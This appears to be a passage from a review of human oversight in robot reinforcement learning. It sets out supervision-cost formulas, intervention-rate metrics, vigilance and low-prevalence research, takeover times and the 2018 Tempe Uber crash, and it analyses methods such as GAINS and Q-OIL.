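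These tests measure whether a robot completes its task, which is far easier to establish than whether it will avoid a rare catastrophe. Twenty successes in twenty trials are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 14%. Showing that a robot falls on fewer than one in 1,000 passes would take about 3,000 unprotected passes without a fall. Saunders and colleagues avoided relying on such a test by leaving a Blocker in place.

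## What supervision costs

A Blocker needs no human time once it is in place, but somebody first has to watch the agent long enough to collect its training data. Saunders and colleagues worked out a simple formula for how long that takes. Suppose the overseer looks at $N_{\text{all}}$ observations, each a state with a proposed action, and spends $t_{\text{human}}$ seconds on each. The total time is

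$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times N_{\text{all}}$$

Most of these observations are harmless, and catastrophic proposals are what the Blocker is short of. If it needs $N_{\text{cat}}$ of them, and only one observation in $\rho$ is catastrophic, the overseer has to sit through everything in between. So $N_{\text{all}} = \rho N_{\text{cat}}$, and

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

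In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 catastrophic examples were enough. Supervision therefore took $0.8 \times 166 \times 120 = 15{,}936$ seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The ratio $\rho$ was this low only because an untrained agent keeps steering into the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid it, and $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. If the agent had behaved this well from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, even though the classifier only had to learn the height of a paddle. That is about 110 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour shifts.

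Training a Blocker therefore takes more human time when the agent is safer. If engineers train the delivery robot in a simulator until it rarely heads for the stairs, someone may have to watch it for 22 hours to collect each catastrophic example. The engineers might still want the Blocker, because they cannot be sure that the robot will behave as safely in the building.

Dangers that are hard to reach also increase the time a human must spend overseeing. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player can die by walking off a ledge, and Saunders and colleagues thought that the algorithms of 2017 might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. They estimated that overseeing this would take a year or more. Even at a tenth of a second per frame, which they treat as the limit of human speed, it would take 347 eight-hour shifts.

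### Testing the remedies against the formula

Saunders and colleagues suggested six ways to reduce this time. The last column applies illustrative values to the 110-day case.

| Remedy | Effect on the formula | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| A Blocker that learns from fewer examples | Lowers $N_{\text{cat}}$ | 11 days with 12 examples |
| An agent that learns from less data | Shortens the wait for rare situations, but may raise $\rho$ | Could rise or fall |
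| An agent that seeks out catastrophes | Lowers $\rho$ | 16 minutes if $\rho$ is 10 |
| Calling the overseer only near danger or in new territory | The overseer sees only part of $N_{\text{all}}$ | 27 hours at 1% |
| Asking the overseer to explain each catastrophe | Adds time per catastrophe, may lower $N_{\text{cat}}$ | 2 hours extra at a minute each, before any saving |
| A model-based agent that recognises dangers it has not tried | May remove the need for catastrophic examples | No estimate possible |

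An agent that seeks out catastrophes seems to need the least of the overseer's time, but the overseer still has to stop 120 attempts, now at a rate of one every eight seconds. Seeking out catastrophes would be reckless with a real robot beside a staircase, but it is harmless in a simulator, where Saunders and colleagues suggest pre-training such an agent.

If the overseer were called selectively, the trigger would have to skip 99.8% of the observations to cut the 110 days back to the original four hours, without skipping a single catastrophic one.

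Explanations may be more worthwhile than they seem. The overseer spends nearly all their time on harmless observations, so taking a minute to explain each of the 120 catastrophes would add little to the total. If the explanations halved the number of examples needed, they would save 55 days. Saunders and colleagues did not test whether explanations reduce the number of examples needed.

### Four kinds of human time

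In this scheme, the overseer labels an action by blocking it or letting it pass, so watching and labelling are a single task. Other systems separate the two, so a figure for human time is hard to interpret unless it is clear whether it includes watching, labelling or both.

| Cost | What the delivery robot's overseer does | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Stands by while the robot drives itself | The length of training |
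| Taking over | Steers the robot away from the stairs | The number and length of takeovers |
| Switching | Puts down other work and finds out where the robot is | The number of calls |
| Labelling | Marks recorded actions as safe or dangerous | The number of labels and the time for each |

In their paper on LazyDAgger, the method that lengthens interventions to avoid rapid switching, Hoque and colleagues combine two of these costs in one measure of the supervisor's burden:

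$$B = L \cdot C_{\text{switch}} + D$$

Here $C_{\text{switch}}$ is the number of times control passes between the agent and the supervisor, $D$ is the number of actions the supervisor performs, and $L$ is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Each takeover involves two switches, so the total time is $20L + 20$ for ten takeovers of two actions each, but only $4L + 20$ for two takeovers of ten actions each.

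An experiment compared LazyDAgger with SafeDAgger on a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric. A person gave help on request, and the robot did not learn during the test. The table gives totals over ten trials, with the burden calculated for two values of $L$.

| | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 2 | 8 |
| Switches | 53 | 21 |
| Supervisor actions | 34 | 43 |
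| Burden if switching takes no time | 34 | 43 |
| Burden if a switch takes as long as ten actions | 564 | 253 |

LazyDAgger required more steering but far fewer switches, so it takes less of the supervisor's time overall once a switch takes longer than 0.28 actions. In three simulated tasks, where programs acted as the supervisor, the break-even points were 0, 4.3 and 7.6 actions. On a delivery robot that acts five times a second, 7.6 actions last about a second and a half, and anyone who has to look up from other work will take longer than that to switch.

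The measure leaves out time spent watching, on the assumption that the supervisor is free between calls for help. This is reasonable when an automatic trigger makes the calls and people trust it enough to stop watching. When a person decides when to take over, watching can be the largest part of the supervisor's work.

### Why the intervention rate hides the watching

Robot-learning papers usually report the intervention rate, the share of training steps in which the overseer is in control. *UniIntervene++*, for instance, reduced it to below 1%. The rate shows how independent the robot has become, but it is a poor guide to how long a person must be present.

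Suppose the delivery robot trains for 40 hours and needs 60 takeovers of ten seconds each. The overseer steers for ten minutes, an intervention rate of 0.4%. If they must watch throughout, they spend 40 hours. If a reliable trigger calls them from other work, and switching adds 20 seconds to each takeover, they spend half an hour. The intervention rate is the same in both cases, but watching throughout takes 80 times as much human time.

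In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), one trained operator supervised every run and stepped in when failure was imminent but still recoverable. The intervention rate fell from 15–20% early in training to 0–3% near the end. Going from 20% to 2% saves about 11 minutes of steering per hour, but the operator still has to watch the whole time to recognise an imminent failure. In *SHaRe-RL* (2025), an industrial assembly system, the operator can take control at any moment by holding down a button, but only if they are standing by.

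Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, call this need for constant vigilance a "human bottleneck" and argue that fatigue, delays and cost limit how long and how widely people can train robots this way. They have an interest in saying so, since they propose a system that works without a person, but the arithmetic supports them. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) measures the burden of supervision more candidly. A human installer took part live in simulated training, and although takeovers filled a small fraction of the session, the researchers used the whole elapsed time as their proxy for that burden.

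Because the rate is based on takeover steps, it can also leave out work done between the robot's attempts. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the operator watched for positions where the robot often failed, put the robot and objects back there by hand, and recorded extra demonstrations.

The intervention rate depends on the operator's instructions as well as the robot. The operator guidelines in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) call for full human control in the first three to five episodes and again after five failures in a row. Interventions can also take more effort than demonstrations, relative to the length of an optimal path, as they did for all eight people who supervised simulated robots for *Q-OIL* (2026). A person who takes over a stalled robot may first have to undo its mistakes.

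### Sharing one person among many robots

If overseers spend most of their time watching, having each one watch several robots at once is an obvious way to reduce the labor needed. *HELP* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which two people supervise twelve robots. One wears a virtual-reality headset and steers whichever robot needs help. The other walks the floor, monitors the robots continuously and resets them after each attempt. This takes far fewer people than assigning one to each robot, but half the staff still spend their time watching and resetting.

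*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies how to divide a few people's attention among many robots that share one policy. Its preferred rule, C.U.R., sends people first to robots that have failed and need a physical reset, then to robots whose policy is uncertain, and then to robots at risk of failing. During an opening period, though, it leaves failed robots idle, because people produce training data by steering robots but not by resetting them.

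The main experiments used 100 simulated robots and ten programs acting as supervisors, over 10,000 steps. After training, the researchers ran each policy for another 10,000 steps in which the supervisors could only reset failed robots. The table gives the number of successes. Each method had used about the same amount of human time.

| How the human time was spent | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking | Turning a cube in a robot hand |
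|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations before training | 0 | 33 | 70 |
| Help for robots chosen at random | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Help for robots chosen by C.U.R. | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |

Human help during training was far more useful than the same time spent on demonstrations beforehand. Which robot received the help mattered much less, and in the cube task choosing at random did better than C.U.R. C.U.R. did lead on return on human effort during training, but these results make the headline claim that it achieves up to 8.8 times the return of other methods less impressive.

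In the two walking tasks, 25 and 50 supervisors achieved similar numbers of successes, and ten gave the best return on effort. A single supervisor spent the whole time on resets and still fell behind. Each reset took five steps, so one supervisor could do at most 2,000 in a run, or 20 per robot. If the robots fail more often than once in 500 steps, one supervisor can't keep up with the resets and has no time to teach the robots to fail less.

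The measure itself is also odd. With $N$ robots and $M$ people, return on human effort is the expected value of

$$\frac{M}{N} \cdot \frac{\text{total reward}}{1 + \text{total time spent helping}}$$

The score doesn't count time spent waiting for a call. Because the number of supervisors, $M$, is in the numerator, adding ten people who never help would double a ten-person team's score, whereas an employer paying by the hour would want idle staff to lower it.

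Hoque and colleagues also assume that people switch between robots instantly and always understand the situation. If each delivery robot needs ten seconds of steering every 500 seconds, one person with no switching time could serve 50 robots. If the person also needs 20 seconds to understand the situation, each call lasts 30 seconds and the limit drops to 16, which is reachable only if no two robots need help at once. When two people supervised four real robot arms that pushed blocks, C.U.R. still outperformed the alternatives, but by a small margin.

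Switching time probably varies from person to person. *Attune* (2026), a tool that records where operators look while they supervise several robots, showed that gaze patterns differed between operators. *Physical AI* sensibly warns against treating any ratio of people to robots as a universal rule.

### Paying by the query

An agent can also ask its overseer questions so that the overseer doesn't have to watch it. *How to Train Your Agent* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2022) tested a method called JPAL-HA on a small grid island surrounded by water. Before it acts, the agent may propose two moves. The overseer chooses the better one and says whether either would be fatal. If so, the agent asks about the other moves available from that square, and so learns which are fatal without making them. It always asks on its first visit to a square, and after $f$ questions there it asks again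 with probability $0.95^f$.

Over 1,000 simulated training runs, JPAL-HA averaged 26 such queries and 0.02 deaths per run. An earlier method, Parenting, needed the same number of queries but averaged 0.07 deaths. Asking about fatal moves therefore made training safer with almost no extra queries. Making the agent ask less readily reduced queries by only 7%, from 25.9 to 24.0, but raised deaths more than sixfold, to 0.13 per run.

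Eight participants then trained a small real robot on the same grid, taking five minutes and four seconds on average. The paper's response time of 5.9 seconds per query is based on the fastest computer session. The average works out at 8.3 seconds per query on a computer and 11.3 with the robot. The total supervision time is short mainly because the island is small. Camera images never repeat exactly, so a robot that used them as states and counted its earlier questions in each one would keep asking indefinitely unless it could group similar states.

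Supervision can take a lot of human time even when each question is quick to answer. A later study, *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), used a simulated racing car to compare a new method, DROPJ, with an older one, ReQueST. Both methods gather human feedback inside a learned simulator, so the car causes no accidents in the original game during training.

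| | ReQueST | DROPJ |
|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 1.7 seconds | 7.9 seconds |
| Answers needed for the best policy | 3,675 | 500 |
| Time spent answering | 102 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Time spent driving in the learned simulator | None | 5 minutes |
| Time spent waiting for the computer | 242 minutes | No comparable wait |

Few papers account for human time this carefully, including the time spent waiting, but the table omits the time spent recording 600 drives in the original game. The researchers used these recordings to build the simulator and treat them as given. If each drive took about 30 seconds, like those in the learned simulator, recording them took five hours, several times as long as all the feedback for DROPJ.

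### Hours in real-robot training

The reported human time for even a simple demonstration on a real robot varies widely. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) reports about 48 seconds per demonstration, including resets, so 150 demonstrations took two hours. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), 200 demonstrations of opening a drawer took about two working days. Assuming eight-hour days, that is nearly five minutes each, or six times as long. The tasks differ, and the figure in working days may also include breaks and setup that the figure in seconds leaves out. The reinforcement learning in *Beyond Imitation* ran for 9.4 hours with nobody present, which was possible because the robot practised in simulation.

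Total hours for training with interventions are harder to find. Peng and colleagues give an unusually clear figure of seven minutes of supervision for the delivery robot. *Mulligan* (2026) compares the human and robot time behind several real-world reinforcement learning systems, two of which rely on human interventions. The papers on those two systems plot the intervention rate over the course of training, but don't give the number of interventions or the total time people spent on them for any task. *Mulligan*'s own robot times exclude resets, placing objects and the operator's pauses.

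To make figures comparable, researchers could start by counting person-hours from when anyone has to be present until they can leave, including resets and pauses. They could then divide the total among watching, steering, switching and labelling, and state the number of interventions, their average length and the operator's instructions. *Physical AI* proposes measuring the gain in capability per human-hour or robot-hour, alongside takeover frequency and safety incidents. Studies of safe exploration need to report incidents alongside hours, because an overseer can always save time by letting more unsafe actions through. For example, the JPAL-HA setting with fewer queries would look like an improvement if queries were the only measure.

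## How reliably people intervene

Supervision protects the robot only if the overseer notices a danger, recognises it as one and acts in time. People sometimes fail at each of these steps, so it makes sense to treat the overseer as a detector with an error rate, like the anomaly predictor.

The share of dangers caught does not reveal why the overseer missed the rest, a limitation that *Beyond detection rate* identifies in much research on attention. Signal detection theory separates two causes. *Sensitivity*, written $d'$, is how well a person can tell dangerous situations from harmless ones. The *criterion*, $c$, is how much evidence they want before they act. In the simplest version of the theory, the share of dangers caught, $H$, and the share of harmless situations that trigger an intervention, $F$, are

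$$H = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad F = \Phi\left(-\frac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A third cause is a *lapse*, in which the person looks away or thinks about something else and responds to nothing. The table shows four imaginary overseers.

| Overseer | $d'$ | $c$ | Dangers missed | Harmless situations stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, with a neutral criterion | 3 | 0 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
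| Reluctant to step in | 3 | 1 | 30.9% | 0.6% |
| Poor at telling danger from safety | 1 | 0 | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| Like the attentive overseer, but absent-minded a quarter of the time | 3 | 0 | 30.0% | 5.0% |

The last three overseers miss about the same number of dangers but need different kinds of help. A clearer camera image might help an overseer who can't tell danger from safety, but it would do little for one who isn't watching.

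### Attention during a long watch

In 1943, the British Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, the practical aim was to find the best shift length. Mackworth built a test in which a clock hand moved in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump, which the observer had to report. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that detection fell steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that.

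This *vigilance decrement* has appeared in many experiments since. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research and explains that the cause is still disputed. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found an average fall in sensitivity of 0.71 standardised units, which would mean that people become worse at telling signals from other events. But observers in these tests raise very few false alarms. If the false alarm rate is already close to zero, a growing reluctance to respond lowers only the detection rate, and the usual formulas then show a loss of sensitivity that has not occurred.

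One research group tested this objection by asking people to spot the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words. The stream also included lures, names of animals without four legs, which tempted people into false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to only the targets and lures, the loss of sensitivity disappeared but the reluctance remained. Klein and Feltmate think it is unwarranted to conclude that no task causes a loss of sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues report that recent studies using a finer method agree that reluctance and lapses are causes, but only some also found a loss of sensitivity.

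The reluctance may arise because observers tend to overestimate at first how often signals occur, then respond less often to match what they see. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that supported this explanation. It would apply to someone who starts work beside the delivery robot expecting trouble every few minutes and sees none all morning.

The size of the problem depends on the task. Teichner (1972) analysed 37 studies with simple signals and found that detection depended mainly on the kind of signal and how well people detected it at the start. A robot driving straight at a staircase is much easier to notice than a double jump of a clock hand. But supervision often lasts far longer than half an hour. It took 4.5 hours in the Atari experiments, and some mislabelled frames in Road Runner got into the Blocker's training data.

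### Rare dangers

People also miss more signals when the signals are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often one was present. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found this *low-prevalence effect* in searches for letters, road hazards, skin lesions and signs of breast cancer. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found it among people looking for several kinds of target at once.

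Professionals also miss many targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though the rarity of targets may not be the only reason for the screeners' rate.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each comparison, targets appeared in 1% to 30% of trials in one condition and in 40% to 60% in the other. When targets were rarer, people were much more reluctant to report one, with a standardised difference of 1.80, but their sensitivity did not change significantly. In the table of imaginary overseers, moving the criterion from 0 to 1 raises misses from 6.7% to 30.9%, so a change in criterion alone can produce an increase as large as the one Wolfe and colleagues found.

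The pooled figure may be too high. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can mean that studies with weak results went unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The evidence for the effect's direction is much stronger than the evidence for its size. The effect did not differ significantly between professional searchers and novices, so experience is unlikely to remove the problem.

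Feedback after every trial increased the reluctance by about 0.97 standardised units compared with no feedback. This seems to contradict Mackworth, who found that telling observers how they were doing reduced the decline in vigilance. A possible explanation is that feedback keeps people engaged but also shows them how rare the targets are, because in a search with few targets nearly all the feedback confirms that "nothing there" was correct.

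A robot's overseer gets one-sided feedback. When they hesitate and the robot turns away from the stairs by itself, they learn that stepping in was unnecessary, but when they step in, they never see whether the robot would have fallen. If results from laboratory search tasks carry over, this should make them slower to intervene as training goes on. People who get no feedback sometimes drift the other way, counting milder cases as targets when clear ones become rare. An overseer who did this would start stopping the robot for small wobbles.

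People may also miss rare targets because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured mind wandering in 60 people who searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attribute most misses of rare targets to it. This fits Klein and Feltmate's warning that periods of inattention are hard to tell apart from a combination of reluctance and lower sensitivity.

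Dangers in robot training can be far rarer than any of these targets. In Pong, catastrophic proposals fell from one in 166 to about one in 100,000 as the agent learned. Most of the pooled low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, and none had targets in less than 1%, so they don't show how many dangers an overseer would miss at one in 100,000. Search also differs from supervision in timing, because a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, whereas a robot keeps driving. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out the same difference between search and vigilance tests.

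### Time to take over

An overseer who recognises the danger still needs time to act. The largest body of evidence comes from automated driving, where a car signals its driver to take back control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. The averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20 seconds. People took longer if they were holding a device or looking at another task, and less time if the situation was urgent, if they had practised a take-over before, or if the warning was a sound or vibration.

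At 1.5 metres per second, the delivery robot travels about 4 metres in the 2.7 seconds an average response takes, and it needs another 0.75 metres to stop. A warning would therefore have to come when the robot is nearly 5 metres from the stairs, or earlier if the overseer responds more slowly than average. Suppose that one overseer's response times are normally distributed with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second. The five-step prediction described earlier gives the overseer 1.1 seconds before the last chance to brake, which would be enough only about 5% of the time. A twenty-step prediction gives 4.1 seconds, which would be enough 92% of the time.

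These figures are a rough guide for robot training. A driver is already sitting at the controls, while an overseer called from other work may first have to find the right screen. Drivers in experiments also know a take-over is likely, since the experiment is usually about take-overs.

### Complacency and the Tempe crash

People also watch less carefully when an automatic system seems to be watching for them, a tendency known as *automation complacency*. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people steer a simulated aircraft, manage its fuel, and catch engine faults that an automatic monitoring system missed. After about 20 minutes, those whose system had a constant reliability noticed far fewer of its failures than those whose system alternated between high and low reliability. When monitoring the engines was the only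 task, people did well in both conditions.

Competing tasks therefore matter as much as trust, which is a problem for any scheme meant to free the overseer for other work. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) also reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

The best-documented fatal case involved a person whose job was to watch a system under development. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator behind the wheel who was supposed to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report on the collision:

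| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected Herzberg, but did not classify her as a pedestrian then or later |
| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and failed to predict her path correctly |
| 1.2 seconds | It recognised that a collision was imminent, and a programmed delay held back any braking for one second |
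| About 1 second | The operator looked up at the road |
| 0.2 seconds | An alarm sounded and the car began to slow down |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. They relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies during that second. Volvo had built its own emergency braking into the car, but this was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

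The operator was streaming a television programme on a phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down. The board named this failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also listed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely looked at the footage.

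The case shows why an overseer who watches continuously is more useful than one who only responds to alarms. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for any human response to help, but a person looking at the road could have seen Herzberg several seconds earlier. The case also shows that the errors of a system and its overseer can have a common cause, because a car that usually drives well can lead its operator to look at a phone instead of the road.

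### Late interventions in robot training

Researchers have only recently begun to measure how consistently people intervene when they supervise learning robots. For *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 videos in which a robot arm failed at one of 52 tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would have stepped in. For both operators, more than half of the interventions differed by over 10 frames between viewings. At 30 frames per second, that is a third of a second, in which the delivery robot would travel half a metre. For the less consistent operator, 13% differed by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds, in which the robot would travel five metres.

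Two operators are too few to generalize from. The task was also easier than live supervision, because every video contained a failure and, after the first viewing, the operators knew what was coming. The study measured differences in timing, so it can't show how often someone would miss a failure.

Inconsistent timing is a problem for RLIF because it penalizes the program for being stopped, and when the overseer is late, the penalty falls on the wrong action. If the overseer steps in only some of the time, the same action seems bad on some occasions and harmless on others. GAINS keeps the −1 penalty and adds a reward of 10 for completing the task. It estimates a range of possible returns for each action instead of a single average. Each of its two value networks produces 25 estimates, from the worst returns to the best. To guard against overestimation, the program drops the two highest of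 the combined 50 when it calculates a learning target.

To choose an action in state $s_t$, the program draws several candidates $a_i$ from the policy and compares only the lower part of each range:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_i \sim \pi(\cdot\mid s_t)} \;\sum_{j:\,\tau_j \le \tau_{\text{th}}} z_{\tau_j}(s_t,a_i)$$

Here $z_{\tau_j}$ is the estimated $\tau_j$-quantile of the return, and $\tau_{\text{th}}$ is 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the task. Suppose that cutting a corner near the stairs returns 10 in 80% of cases and −1 in the 20% where the overseer reacts, while a wider turn always returns 7. Cutting the corner returns 7.8 on average, so an ordinary agent chooses it. With $\tau_{\text{th}} = 0.5$, GAINS averages over the worst half of cases, where cutting the corner returns 5.6, so it chooses the wider turn. An overseer can therefore influence the agent even by reacting only some of the time.

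GAINS did much better than competing methods in the hardest simulated tasks. It arranged boxes successfully in 94% of trials, which the paper reports as an improvement of 44% over RLIF and 67% over HIL-SERL. On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, its success rate passed 90% after 35 to 60 minutes of training. When the researchers removed the cautious choice of actions from the box task, success fell by 13.4% and each training run had an average of 28 more safety violations.

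These results show that GAINS learns well from human interventions, but they don't show that it does so because it tolerates bad timing. Zhang and colleagues did not vary how late or inconsistent the overseer's interventions were. In the simulated tasks, people decided when to intervene, but trained policies supplied the corrections. For the box task and a rope task, where GAINS had its clearest lead, the researchers had trained those policies with GAINS, so the corrections may have suited GAINS better than the other methods.

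The method also offers little protection against very rare dangers. Each network makes 25 estimates, and each estimate represents about 4% of outcomes, so a shortcut that ends in a fall once in 2,000 trips would barely change any of them.

### Poor corrections and stalled progress

*Q-OIL* examined what people do after they take over. Its eight participants supervised a simulated robot arm in three tasks, which produced about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers trained a separate policy for each task and used its value estimates to judge every action. If $n(s,a)$ is the estimated number of steps to the goal after action $a$ in state $s$, and $a^*$ is the best action, the score is

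$$\text{Subopt}(s,a) = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)}$$

A perfect action scores 1, while human demonstrations averaged 1.91 and interventions 3.16. By this estimate, the robot was further from its goal after 30% of interventions than when the person took over. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

This is worse than most learning methods assume, but the estimates may understate how reliable people are. A trained policy has learned one good way to do the task, so a person who grasps an object from the other side may appear to be losing progress. Participants also controlled a hand that could move in three directions and open or close but not rotate, a restriction that seems unfamiliar.

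The timing of interventions also differed from the usual assumption. Just before an intervention, the robot's latest action was about as good as at other times, but the robot had made little progress over the preceding steps. According to the study's description of the procedure, participants intervened when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress. If they had been told to do this, the finding partly reflects their instructions.

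Stalled progress is also far from a complete explanation. A model based on it caught 61% of the human interventions in held-out test data, but only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted were real. A model based on single bad actions did worse, at 45% and 11%. These results don't show how people respond to danger, because nothing in the three tasks could do serious harm. An overseer who looked mainly for stalling would let the robot take the shortcut past the stairs, as UniIntervene's trigger would.

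The learning method that came out of this study treats a correction as a suggestion worth trying. Whenever a person is in control, the step earns a small bonus $b$. To stop the bonus from spreading, the program keeps two value estimates with different targets:

$$y_{\text{task}} = r + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'), \qquad y_{\text{opt}} = r + b\,I + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

where $I$ is 1 during an intervention and 0 otherwise. The agent chooses its actions with the second estimate, $Q_{\text{opt}}$, but both targets use the first one for the value of the next state. With a single estimate, a bonus of 0.5 at the edge of the stairs would add almost 0.5 to the value of the step that brought the robot there, since that step leads to an intervention. With two, the bonus stays where the person was steering. As interventions become rarer, the bonus matters less, and bad advice should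 not hold the agent back permanently. A weaker term also makes the agent imitate the corrections.

On two tasks with a two-armed robot, the researchers compared this method with one that was identical except for the bonus.

| | Without bonus | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle placed in the side pocket of a bag (30 trials) | 0% | 50% |
| Coffee beans poured from a tube into a beaker (10 trials) | 30% | 70% |
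| Steps under human control, bag | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Steps under human control, beans | 23.8% | 10.7% |

In tests with simulated corrections of varying quality, methods that imitate the overseer did well with perfect advice but fell behind the proposed method as the advice got worse. This is good evidence that the proposed method tolerates poor corrections, though there were few tests with the coffee beans.

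The study also casts doubt on experiments that use simulated overseers. Six learning methods ranked differently depending on whether the simulated overseer reacted to single bad actions, intervened at random or responded to stalled progress. Only the overseer that responded to stalled progress produced the same ranking as four real people. Several results described earlier, including those for RIFT and for LazyDAgger's simulated tasks, come from simulated overseers and may not hold with human ones.

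GAINS and Q-OIL both make better use of the interventions people make. Neither method can learn from an intervention that never happens, and one that comes too late doesn't prevent the fall.

### When the predictor and the person can both fail

If the overseer looks at the robot only when an alarm sounds, a danger is averted only when the predictor raises the alarm and the person then does the right thing in time. With a predictor that flags a share $p$ of dangers and a person who responds correctly to a share $h$ of those alarms, the share that gets through is

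$$1 - p\,h$$

For $p = 0.99$ and $h = 0.90$, this is $1 - 0.891$, or about 11 dangers in 100. The predictor accounts for one of these and the person for the other ten.

| Predictor flags | Person responds correctly in time | Dangers that get through, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 10.9 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 10.1 |
| 99% | 95% | 6.0 |
| 99% | 99% | 2.0 |

Making the predictor ten times better prevents less than one additional accident per 100 dangers, while halving the person's errors prevents about five. The calculation doesn't require the predictor and the person to fail independently, as long as $h$ comes from alarms about real dangers. A rate measured in easy practice sessions would be too optimistic.

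An overseer who watches between alarms can catch some dangers that the predictor misses. Even if they notice half of these, the number that get through falls only from 10.9 to 10.4 in 100, because most failures happen after an alarm. The hold described earlier is a better remedy. The alarm stops the robot until the person decides, so a slow response only delays the robot. The person can still approve a dangerous action by mistake. If this happens with 2% of the dangers the robot is stopped for, about three in 100 get through, including those the predictor misses.

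That 2% may be hard to achieve if most alarms are false. In the earlier example with a 1% false-positive rate, only about one alarm in 102 was real, which is close to the 1% condition in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, where people missed 30% of targets. If an overseer judged alarms as those people judged images, 31 dangers in 100 would get through. If false alarms were cut until there were as many real alarms as false ones, the corresponding miss rate would be 7%, and only eight dangers in 100 would get through. Judging alarms is a different task from searching images, so these figures are only illustrative.

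### Does a better agent make the overseer worse?

For an overseer who watches continuously, the evidence largely supports the common claim that supervision gets worse as the system improves because the person has less to do. Dangers become rarer as the agent learns, and people are more reluctant to act when dangers are rare. Caruso and colleagues found that the response criterion shifted further when the share of targets dropped more.

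The effect of fewer alarms on the overseer depends on why their number falls. If the agent causes fewer dangers, the remaining alarms are more likely to be false, and the overseer has more reason to dismiss them. The remaining alarms are more likely to be real if the predictor raises fewer false ones, which should make the overseer more careful. The engineers of the Tempe car instead delayed the response to every alarm, including the real ones.

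Accidents can also become rarer as the overseer gets worse, provided the agent causes fewer dangerous situations. If half of 1,000 situations are dangerous and a person misses 7% of them, 35 get through. If only 1% are dangerous and the person misses 30%, three get through. A 7% miss rate can grow at most about fourteenfold, to 100%, so an agent that causes 20 times fewer dangerous situations will have fewer accidents even if the overseer stops paying attention altogether. The risk comes from relying on the overseer's early performance later in training, for example by letting the robot drive faster because somebody is watching.

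Breaks are the best-supported way to counter the decline over time. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour rest or even a telephone call reduced or removed the decline, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. Klein and Feltmate describe a test in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Over 40 hours of training, these interruptions would total four hours. Replacing the overseer every half hour would take 79 handovers, or about 26 minutes if each lasts 20 seconds. It would also require a second person who can do something useful between shifts.

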